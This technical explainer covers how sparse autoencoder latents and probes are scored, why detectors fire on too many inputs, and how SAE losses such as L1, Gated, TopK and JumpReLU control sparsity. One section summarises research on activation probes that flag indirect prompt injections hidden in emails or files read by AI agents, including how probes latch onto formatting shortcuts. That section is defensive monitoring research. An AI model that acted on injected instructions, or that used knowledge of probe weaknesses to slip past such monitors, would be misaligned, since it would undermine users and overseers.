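The latent in the table fires wrongly 70% of the time. Even with a judge that recognises the concept perfectly, its score would range from excellent to poor depending on the test.

| Test texts | Judge's result |
|---|---|
| Strongest activations and random silent texts, in equal numbers | about 100% correct |
| Firings from all activation levels and random silent texts, in equal numbers | about 65% correct |
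| Random texts only | about 98% correct |

The first test does not reveal the problem because the strongest activations are all correct. In the second, 70% of the firings occur where the concept is absent, so the judge wrongly predicts that the latent does not fire there. The high accuracy in the third means little, since a judge that always predicted no firing would be right 97% of the time.

Random texts are even less useful for rare latents. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, and then any description passes if the judge always predicts that the latent is inactive. A latent that fires on nearly every token has the opposite problem, because there are almost no examples where it doesn't fire to show that a description is too broad.

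Near misses are texts that resemble the concept's usual contexts but differ in the respect that matters. Bills's team found a neuron for "don't stop" and noticed that GPT-4's descriptions of it were too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection scoring, explains that such a description can score well in simulation because a judge could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. In excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, most occurrences of "stop" will follow "don't". The negative examples EleutherAI uses in detection are random texts that don't activate the neuron, and these rarely contain "stop" at all. Only passages with "stop" in other contexts would show that the description is too broad.

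In that case the neuron responds to a narrower concept than its name describes. Near misses can reveal over-activation only if they share the concept's vocabulary but lack the concept. Ma and colleagues built such texts by inserting tokens typical of reasoning into passages that contained no reasoning. Sensitivity tests instead check whether a latent fires on new text that contains the concept.

### How much scores vary from test to test

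Scores can also change when researchers repeat the same kind of test with different examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is the average precision of a latent's activations against a language model's labels for whether each text contains the concept. Of the four, it is the most direct test of over-activation.

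They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. They treated values below 0.5 as poor. A value of 1 means perfect agreement between repeated tests, and estimates can fall slightly below zero.

| Score | New random draw of examples (Pythia, Apertus) | New wording of the description (Pythia, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
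| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

For three of the four scores, rewording the description had little effect, but drawing new examples changed the ranking of latents almost completely. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring on another. On Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

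Detection scores averaged over many latents varied much less. On Pythia-160M, the mean scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. One test of a single latent is therefore weak evidence about that latent, and comparisons between groups of latents are more reliable.

### What a plain average hides

A plain average gives every latent the same weight, however often it fires. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial dictionary of M latents for activations with N dimensions. In this dictionary, M − N latents each detect one bigram (a particular pair of adjacent tokens), and the other N reconstruct the entire input but have no individual meaning. If M is much larger than N, the average score is excellent, even though the N meaningless latents do nearly all of the reconstruction.

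Their remedy is to weight each latent's score s_i by its firing rate ν_i:

frequency-weighted score = Σ ν_i s_i / Σ ν_i

Dividing by L0 gives an average over firings instead of latents, so the result estimates the interpretability of a latent picked at random from those active on a token.

If M = 100,000 bigram latents each score 1 and N = 1,000 other latents each score 0, the plain average is 0.99. If one bigram latent and all 1,000 of the other latents fire on each token, the frequency-weighted score is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Splitting a meaningless latent into several rarer ones would not improve the weighted score, as long as the pieces are equally meaningless and their firing rates add up to the original rate.

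Weighting by firing frequency also changed the results for real SAEs. Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, partly to evaluate a penalty on high firing rates. Unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern, but frequency-weighted scores fell as L0 rose for most types of SAE. At every level of sparsity, latents that fired more often tended to have lower scores.

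Frequency weighting counts a barely active latent as much as a strongly active one. The weights also depend on the text, so a latent specific to conversations counts for more on chat data than on web pages.

### Dominance and the DAME benchmark

Zhang and Wang, in a benchmark from October 2026, weight latents by their share of the total activation. For latent i on input x, dominance is

ρ_i(x) = |f_i(x)| / Σ_j |f_j(x)|

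where f_i(x) is the latent's activation and the sum runs over all latents. Averaging over inputs gives the latent's mean dominance. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven types. The median SAE had 7.8% of its activation in its ten most frequent latents, out of thousands, and in some the share exceeded 30%.

Their score, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), works as follows:

1. Rank the latents that fire on at least 80 passages by mean dominance, divide them into quarters and sample 20 from each.
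2. Show a language model the 20 passages that most activate a latent, without the activation values, and ask for one sentence of at most 15 words. (The descriptions actually averaged about 23 words.)
3. Pick one passage each from groups with high, medium and low activation, and ask the judge to rank the three using only the description.
4. Repeat for 20 sets of passages. The score is the share of sets that the judge ranks perfectly.

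The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% accuracy and the other three quarters averaged 64.1%, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference between the two groups is small but statistically clear, and 65% of the SAEs showed it. A single latent's score is much less certain because, with 20 questions and an accuracy near 62%, its standard error is about 11 percentage points.

The next table gives the DAME gap (the most dominant quarter minus the rest) for each type of SAE. The other columns are medians.

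| Type of SAE | L0 | DAME gap (points) | Activation in ten most frequent latents | Highest firing rate of any latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 49 | −5.9 | 15.1% | 74.9% |
| TopK | 100 | −5.1 | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Matryoshka | 50 | −4.0 | 17.7% | 99.6% |
| P-annealing | 292 | −3.2 | 15.5% | 99.4% |
| Standard ReLU | 354 | −1.1 | 10.2% | 99.0% |
| JumpReLU | 682 | +1.1 | 4.5% | 99.8% |
| Gated | 1,383 | +1.7 | 1.1% | 99.9% |

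The first three types directly fix how many latents are active, and the others rely on a penalty. In five of the seven types, the typical SAE has at least one latent that fires on 99% or more of inputs. The last two columns leave out a separate collection of standard ReLU SAEs for GPT-2, whose medians were 4.6% and 70.2%.

Differences in L0 explain some of the differences in dominance. Ten latents that fired on every input with average strength would carry about 10/L0 of the activation, which is 20% for BatchTopK and 0.7% for Gated. The gaps for JumpReLU and Gated were not statistically significant, and Zhang and Wang suspect that those SAEs were not sparse enough. The typical Gated SAE had more active latents than the activations had dimensions.

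Several checks support the overall finding. The one that controls for how often latents fire matters particularly because the detailed protocol appears to take the high and medium groups from consecutive blocks of 20 passages near the top of the ranking. For a latent that fires on a thousand passages, those blocks would have almost equal activations, making the ranking harder whatever the latent responds to. When Zhang and Wang compared dominant latents with others that fire about equally often, the dominant ones still scored 2.1 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.1.

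Allowing longer descriptions didn't remove the gap either. Changing the language models that wrote and judged the descriptions didn't reverse the gap, but its average size on six SAEs varied between 3 and 19 points, so the size means little unless we know which models were used.

Whether a deficit appears also depends on the test. Two SAEs selected for their DAME gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points showed no deficit in a yes-or-no test on the same latents. Such a test treats all activations above zero alike, whereas DAME requires the description to predict their strength.

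Artificial data provide a check without a judge. Zhang and Wang trained 210 SAEs on activations built from known concepts and, for each latent, found the concept most reliably present when it fired. They then computed

(precision − π) / (1 − π)

where π is the concept's prevalence. The value is 1 if the latent never fires without the concept and about 0 if it fires independently of it. In SAEs with 1,024 latents, the dominant quarter averaged 0.085 and the rest 0.104. Dominant latents were less selective, but both values are low, so over-activation was by no means confined to them.

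A related analysis suggests that the dominant latents fire for more than one concept. Their activations had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best-matching single concept and 0.62 with the best-matching pair, counting the pair as present when either concept was. The other latents showed a smaller increase, from 0.27 to 0.36.

The evidence from larger language models is mixed. Dominant latents scored lower in 75% of the SAEs tested on Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those tested on three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is no more often than expected by chance.

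A high DAME score doesn't rule out over-activation, because the judge only has to put passages in the right order. A latent that is slightly active on every input, and more active the more strongly its concept is present, could achieve a perfect ranking. At a threshold of zero, its precision would be no higher than the concept's prevalence.

### What firing-rate histograms can show

A firing-rate histogram shows how many latents fire on a given share of inputs, usually on a logarithmic scale. It requires no descriptions or judge, and it reveals dead latents and ones that fire almost constantly. Averages miss the almost constantly firing latents because there are so few. In the benchmark, typically 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fired on more than 90% of inputs, which is three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,384. The highest share was 10.2%, in a JumpReLU SAE on Pythia.

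The histogram also shows how L0 is spread over the dictionary. It distinguishes a dictionary whose latents all fire at similarly low rates from one with the same L0 in which a few latents fire constantly and many fire very rarely.

Estimates of low firing rates depend on the size of the sample. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire an average of 0.12 times in a sample of 12,000 tokens, so it will usually look dead. With about 122,000 tokens, Zhang and Wang found almost no latents that never fired. But when they counted latents active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens as dead, the median share of dead latents ranged from almost none to about 80%, depending on the type of SAE.

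A histogram of firing rates cannot show whether the firings are correct. Randomly shuffling each latent's activations among the inputs would remove any connection to a concept but leave every firing rate unchanged. If a latent fires much more often than its concept occurs, many of its firings must be wrong. But a latent that fires rarely could have any precision, and the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles would look perfectly sparse.

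A histogram also doesn't show when several latents split one direction. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet adding either latent's decoder direction to the model's activations had a very similar effect on how strongly the model predicted the word "aim" across 18 prompts. The histogram would count them as two separate, rarely active latents.

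## Why detectors fire on too many inputs

A detector can fire when its concept is absent because its threshold is too low or its direction matches something other than the concept. A low threshold lets through interference, the small signals that a detector picks up from unrelated concepts. A detector can learn the wrong direction when concepts often occur together, or when something other than the concept can predict the training labels.

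### Interference from unrelated concepts

Interference comes from the overlapping directions of concepts in superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain. If concept i has strength f_i and a direction d_i of length 1, the readout for concept j is

d_j·x = f_j + Σ f_i (d_i·d_j)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts and gives the interference. It can cause false negatives as well as false positives, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out, because it can also pull the readout below the threshold when concept j is present.

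Each overlap is small when a layer has many dimensions, but the overlaps add up when an input contains many concepts. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, 16,384 concepts share 768 dimensions, and a concept's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. An average input contains 34 concepts. Two random directions in D dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√D, so k unrelated concepts at strength 1 produce interference with a standard deviation of about √(k/D). In 768 dimensions, this is 0.21 for 34 concepts and 0.3 for 70.

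Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of inputs. The detector's readout averages 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, with normally distributed interference of standard deviation 0.3 in both cases. Changing the threshold then has the following effect:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Firing rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.96% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 16% | 17% | 6% |
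| 0.5 | 95% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 56% |
| 0.91 | 62% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 84% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the detector finds nearly every instance of the concept, but 94% of its firings are false. Raising the threshold to 0.75 brings the firing rate close to the concept's true frequency. Even then, 44% of firings are false and the detector misses one instance in five.

A threshold that suits the training data may be far too low for natural data, where the concept is rarer. If half of the training inputs contain the concept, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors, and 95% of firings on such data are correct. On natural data, where 1% of inputs contain the concept, 17% of firings at the same threshold are correct, and the threshold with the fewest errors is 0.91. Researchers often train probes on balanced data or give rare examples extra weight, which has a similar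 effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave rare examples extra weight when training their supervised probes, but then reset each probe's threshold on separate data with natural frequencies.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that a threshold filters out interference as long as the total interference stays below the margin the threshold leaves. That margin shrinks when a concept's strength varies, because a weak instance can look like interference. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made concept strengths in their benchmark more variable, the F1 score fell for every type of SAE they tested.

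### Correlated concepts and feature hedging

The supervised probes on SynthSAEBench had a higher F1 score than the best SAEs, although both used the same activations with the same overlaps, so interference alone does not explain why SAEs make poor detectors. Thresholds may account for part of the gap, because the benchmark tunes each probe's threshold but counts any SAE activation above zero as a firing. The SAEs' directions can also be wrong, because the reconstruction loss is sometimes lower for a direction that mixes several concepts.

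Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this effect in SAEs with fewer latents than there are concepts. In the simplest case, an SAE had one latent for two concepts, and the second occurred only with the first, as "dog" does with "animal". The loss was lowest when the latent pointed between the first concept's direction and the sum of both directions. With enough latents for all the concepts, the SAE learned the correct directions despite the correlation.

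A small calculation shows why mixing reduces the loss. Suppose an SAE has a latent for umbrellas but none to spare for rain, and that rain is present in 60% of the inputs with umbrellas. Both concepts have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the latent adds the umbrella direction plus m times the rain direction, the average squared error on inputs with umbrellas is

0.4m² + 0.6(1 − m)²

The error is lowest at m = 0.6, where it is 0.24, compared with 0.6 for a pure umbrella direction (m = 0). If the encoder direction has the same rain component, the latent scores 0.6 on inputs with rain and no umbrella, and will fire on them unless its threshold is above 0.6.

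Concepts that rarely occur together have the opposite effect. The decoder's bias adds a typical amount of rain to every reconstruction, so a latent for sunglasses can reduce the error by subtracting some of it. A detector with this negative component may miss sunglasses in the rain.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial activations made from 50 concepts in 100 dimensions. The concepts had perpendicular directions, which ruled out interference, but their occurrences were correlated. Each concept fired with a probability between 5% and 34.5%, and an average input contained 11 concepts, so the true L0 was 11. The paper used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch and so fix the average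 number of active latents per input.

With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned every concept correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in correlated concepts, and the latents for common concepts were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures. A related post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, suggests that an SAE with too high an L0 has several ways to reconstruct the input almost perfectly, so the loss no longer singles out the correct one.

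Only the high setting necessarily makes latents fire too often. If 18 latents are active and only 11 concepts are present, at least seven firings are false even when each latent has its own concept, so overall precision cannot exceed 61%. With five active latents, overall recall cannot exceed 45%, and the latents still respond to the wrong concepts even though they fire too rarely on average.

To find out why training prefers mixtures at low L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took a dictionary with the correct directions and allowed it only five active latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. They also proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, because some small change towards mixing always reduces it.

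Setting L0 slightly below its true value is enough to make latents mix concepts. In a smaller example with five concepts and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8, and four latents took on part of the concept that correlated with theirs. In the post's example, with a true L0 of 5, allowing only four active latents gave a lower error for mixed directions (0.42) than for the correct ones (0.53).

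These results undermine a common way of comparing SAEs, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the SAE with the lower error. At low L0, this would lead us to choose a worse dictionary over a perfect one.

### Searching for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that does not require known concepts. If many latents contain parts of the same concepts, their decoder directions overlap more. The proposed metric is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

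c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

Here d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. To choose L0, researchers train SAEs at a range of L0 values and pick the one where c_dec is lowest. In the 50-concept example, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They tested this metric, and another based on how strongly activations project onto the decoder directions, on SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. As an independent check, they measured how well simple classifiers restricted to a few latents performed on more than 100 labelled tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, close to where the metrics indicated low mixing. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

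This is reasonable evidence that many SAEs are too sparse for classification, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true L0. The tests covered only three layers in two models, and success on labelled tasks does not show that each latent matches one of the model's own concepts. The metrics also gave less precise estimates of the true L0 than they did on the artificial data. In one Gemma layer, the projection metric rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above 200.

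A single L0 may not be correct for all latents. In the SAEs for another Gemma layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become more specific and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This could explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did better at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which use one threshold for all latents after training.

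If L0 has to change during training, the direction matters. In the artificial data, an SAE whose L0 gradually fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct concepts, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. Another remedy is to add together the reconstruction errors at a low and a high L0. With a suitable weighting of the two errors, this recovered the correct concepts in the post's small example, but the post reports no test on a language model.

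### Harder conditions in SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench combines several of these problems. Its SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, and about two-thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept occurs only with a more general one. The true L0 is 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values between 15 and 45, and none came close to a perfect F1 score at any L0. Choosing L0 well therefore does not make up for having too few latents.

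Stronger correlations between concepts generally improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. The effect was small, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think interference and the hierarchies probably outweighed it.

Good reconstruction also did not reliably indicate selectivity here. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the input on their own, had the best F1 even though they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but poor F1. When the benchmark packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, their reconstruction improved while their F1 fell, because they used the overlaps between directions to reduce the error without finding the concepts.

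A sparsity penalty can also favour a simple cue over the concept itself, even when the dictionary is perfect. Ma and colleagues argue this for reasoning, which they model as variation across many directions. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and the SAE has the standard loss with an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best value for a latent whose direction has strength a in the input is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a cue word with strength 1 along one direction keeps 0.9 of its strength. A behaviour of the same total strength spread evenly over 100 directions has strength 0.1 along each, so the penalty removes it. The analysis leaves out how SAEs learn their dictionaries, but it offers one explanation for why many supposed reasoning latents respond to particular words.

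### Shortcuts in the labels

A supervised probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. If horses in the training images usually stand on grass, a probe can do well by detecting grass.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for such shortcuts in probes for 148 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet50. For each object, they trained a second probe using the first probe's false positives as its positive examples. The second probe was trained without any images of the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original.

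This comparison may exaggerate the problem. The original probe selected the images, so the second probe partly copies it, including what it gets right. A false positive for "horse" might be a cow, which shares real features with horses. Changing the backgrounds tests the problem more directly. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues placed the objects on random backgrounds, the accuracy of standard probes fell from 0.83 to 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggested training with hard negatives, which are negative examples that closely resemble the concept, but did not test this.

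*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes a shortcut that is easier to remove. Probes were supposed to find node A in a diagram and report its colour, but they reported the colour of the image patch they were reading. The researchers added diagrams without node A and gave them a separate label, so patch colour alone no longer determined the answer.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a file. Probes on the agent's activations can flag suspicious material for a slower second check. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested such probes on six language models working as agents in four simulated applications, including banking and travel booking. They measured the probes' false alarms and the effect of hard negatives.

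The usual negative examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations. They differ from the positive examples in position and length as well as in the injection. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. To separate these cues from the injection, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with four variants at the same point in the same task:

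- a clean twin, without the injection
- a look-alike, with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop
- a plain-text attack, with the attacker's request but not its formatting

A good probe should flag only the last of these. The researchers then trained new probes with extra negatives (clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from clean conversations) and extra positives (plain-text attacks). The test used different tasks and different harmless notices. The table gives the median share of each variant that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

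| Probe and application | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, seen in training | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| With hard negatives, seen in training | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| Standard, new application | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| With hard negatives, new application | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the new training data rather than the new training recipe. Probes trained with the new recipe on the standard data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. Each kind of negative example mainly removed the shortcut that caused false alarms on inputs of that kind. Adding only clean twins cut the false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, but the rate on look-alikes was still 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the rate on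 twins was still 37%.

The correction also depended partly on the formatting used in training. When harmless notices appeared in two other attack formats, the new probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. Hard negatives therefore help most when developers know which cues a probe might be using.

The new probes raise far fewer false alarms than standard probes. If 1% of items contain an attack, standard probes at the 0.5 threshold would send 315,000 of every million items in familiar applications to the second check, and at most 3% of those could contain an attack. The new probes would send 74,000, of which up to 14% could contain an attack.

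At the 0.5 threshold, detection of plain-text attacks in new applications fell from 95% to 58% because the new probes gave lower scores overall. They still ranked these attacks above their clean counterparts more reliably than the standard probes did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78).

A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms on normal material without stopping a probe from relying on a shortcut. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal material in the training applications, standard probes still flagged 22% of look-alikes in those applications, while the new probes flagged 2%. But when they set the threshold on normal material from a new application, the standard probes caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the new probes caught 74%. Which probe is better in a new application therefore depends on how much of the harmless material there resembles an attack.

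## Losses that limit how many detectors fire on each input

An SAE's encoder computes a score for every latent on every input, and interference leaves many of those scores slightly above zero. Training must therefore keep most latents off. A penalty on L0, the number of active latents, would do this directly, but L0 changes only in whole steps, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly. The main training methods differ in how they solve this problem.

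### The L1 penalty

The standard SAE loss replaces the count of active latents with the sum of their activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

For an active latent whose decoder direction d has length 1, a small increase in activation changes the reconstruction loss at the rate −2d·(x − x̂) and the penalty at the rate λ. These rates cancel when the reconstruction falls short of x by λ/2 along d. The penalty pushes every active latent towards zero with equal strength, whether its activation is large or small, correct or false. In Ma and colleagues' example, where λ was 0.2, this push would remove a stray activation of 0.05, but it also weakened the true signal from the cue word.

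Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with an L1 penalty tend to underestimate latent activations, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by freezing a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searching for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. For SAEs trained with L1, these activations were higher on average than the ones the encoder had produced.

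Training can also reduce the L1 penalty without reducing the number of active latents. For example, halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

A further problem is that a ReLU latent cannot both filter out interference and measure a concept's strength accurately, because the same bias affects whether it fires and how strongly. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and keeping out most interference requires a threshold of 0.75. The latent outputs only the excess over the threshold, which is 0.25. Multiplying the encoder's weights and bias by four restores the output to 1, but a concept of strength 1.3 then produces an output of 2.2 instead of 1.3.

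### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave these two jobs to separate parts of the encoder:

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f = 1[π > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The gate, 1[π > 0], is 1 for latents with a positive gate score and 0 for the others. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so a latent's magnitude counts only if its gate is open. The loss has three terms:

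L = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term cannot train the gate because the gate is a step function, which has zero gradient on both sides of its jump. The third term trains it by reconstructing x from the gate scores through a frozen copy of the decoder. A reconstruction loss and the sparsity penalty therefore both act on a latent's gate score, as they do on an activation in a standard SAE, while only the reconstruction loss acts on its magnitude. The copy is frozen so that the gate scores, which the penalty shrinks, do not distort the dictionary.

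In tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs no longer produced reconstructions that were systematically too small. They often needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs to reconstruct the input about as accurately.

Removing shrinkage explains only part of this gain. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took a standard SAE, froze its directions and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with the Gated SAE. The Gated SAE must therefore also have learned better directions, which matter for selectivity.

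The L1 penalty still determines when a gate opens, so it can remove weak true activations along with false ones. The third term also increases the compute needed for each training update by about 50%.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK drops the penalty altogether. Makhzani and Frey proposed the idea in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models as large as GPT-4:

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

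L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The K latents with the highest scores receive a gradient from the reconstruction loss, and nothing pushes their activations towards zero. In the refinement test described above, TopK activations showed no systematic shrinkage.

Latents outside the top K on an input receive no gradient from it, so a latent that never reaches the top K never learns. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. Gao and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that trains latents that have not fired for about 10 million tokens. The highest-scoring of these, typically 512, learn to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave. This loss, combined with initializing each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, kept dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

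Some evidence suggests that TopK also removes false firings. Gao and colleagues used a program that describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. At similar L0, the share of firings that matched the patterns (precision) was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, while the share of matching text on which the latents fired (recall) was slightly lower. This may not hold for concepts too complex to describe with such patterns.

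TopK's weakness is that it lets the same number of latents fire on every input, so a latent can fire with a very low score when the input contains few concepts. In several SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that a latent for the first token of a text was active on about 30% of tokens. Its activation was usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on first tokens. On other tokens it was much smaller and had no apparent meaning, and they suspect these smaller activations are interference.

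*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit on active detectors to a whole batch. For n inputs, the SAE keeps the n × K highest activations, regardless of which inputs they come from. The following example has two inputs and K = 2.

| Input | Four highest scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with many concepts | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
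| Token with few concepts | 2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 0.3 | 2 |

After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead of selecting the largest activations across the batch, so an input's active latents don't depend on the other inputs. The threshold is the smallest activation BatchTopK kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

In one BatchTopK SAE, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts occurred mostly on the marker that begins each text, which carries little information. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

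*Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as equivalent to a sparsity penalty whose weight λ adjusts separately for each input, and BatchTopK as equivalent to one whose λ is the same across the batch. BatchTopK is still used, for example for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). But it applies one threshold to all latents, even if some receive much stronger interference than others.

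### JumpReLU and the straight-through estimator

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold θ_i. If z_i is the latent's score, its activation is

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

The loss penalises L0 itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents with z_i > θ_i. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, leaving out a concept of strength a adds a² to the reconstruction loss, while including it adds λ to the penalty. The best threshold is therefore √λ. Weaker activations disappear and stronger ones keep their full value.

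Gradient descent cannot find this threshold from individual inputs. A tiny change in θ_i usually leaves the latent on or off as before, so the slope of the loss is zero. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few inputs whose scores were just above it. The slope of the average loss is

(E[I | z_i = θ_i] − λ) × p_i(θ_i)

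with I = 2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂)

The first factor is an average over inputs whose scores lie at the threshold. In it, I is the increase in reconstruction loss from switching the latent off, and λ is the decrease in the penalty. The factor p_i(θ_i) is the density of scores at the threshold, which determines how many inputs a small change in the threshold affects.

Hardly any score in a batch lies exactly at the threshold, so the method uses all scores within a narrow window of width ε around it. With N inputs in the batch, the estimated slope is

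(1/(Nε)) Σ (I − λ)

where the sum covers only the inputs in the window.

The straight-through estimator lets ordinary training software compute this. The network uses the real step function when it processes an input. When the software works backwards to find the gradient, it replaces the step's slope with respect to θ_i, which is zero almost everywhere, with −1/ε inside the window and 0 outside. It likewise replaces the slope of the JumpReLU function with −θ_i/ε inside the window and 0 outside. These substitutes are wrong for any single input, but their average over a batch approximates the slope of the average loss.

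For example, suppose θ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, and a latent has scores of 0.02, 0.31, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.94 on five inputs. Assume that the directions are perpendicular and each score equals the concept's true strength. Only 0.47 and 0.53 fall in the window.

- At 0.47 the latent is off, so 0.47 is missing from the reconstruction along d, and I = 2 × 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.47.
- At 0.53 the latent is on and nothing is missing, so I = 0.

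The estimated slope is ((0.47 − 0.4) + (0 − 0.4)) / (5 × 0.1) = −0.66. The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold towards √0.4 ≈ 0.63. With λ = 0.1, the slope would be +0.54 and the threshold would fall towards 0.32.

In this method, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. Only the reconstruction loss trains the encoder and decoder, so the penalty doesn't directly correct a latent that points in the wrong direction. If no scores fall in the window, the threshold doesn't move. Narrowing the window makes the gradient estimate noisier but less biased. The window's exact shape made little difference in tests.

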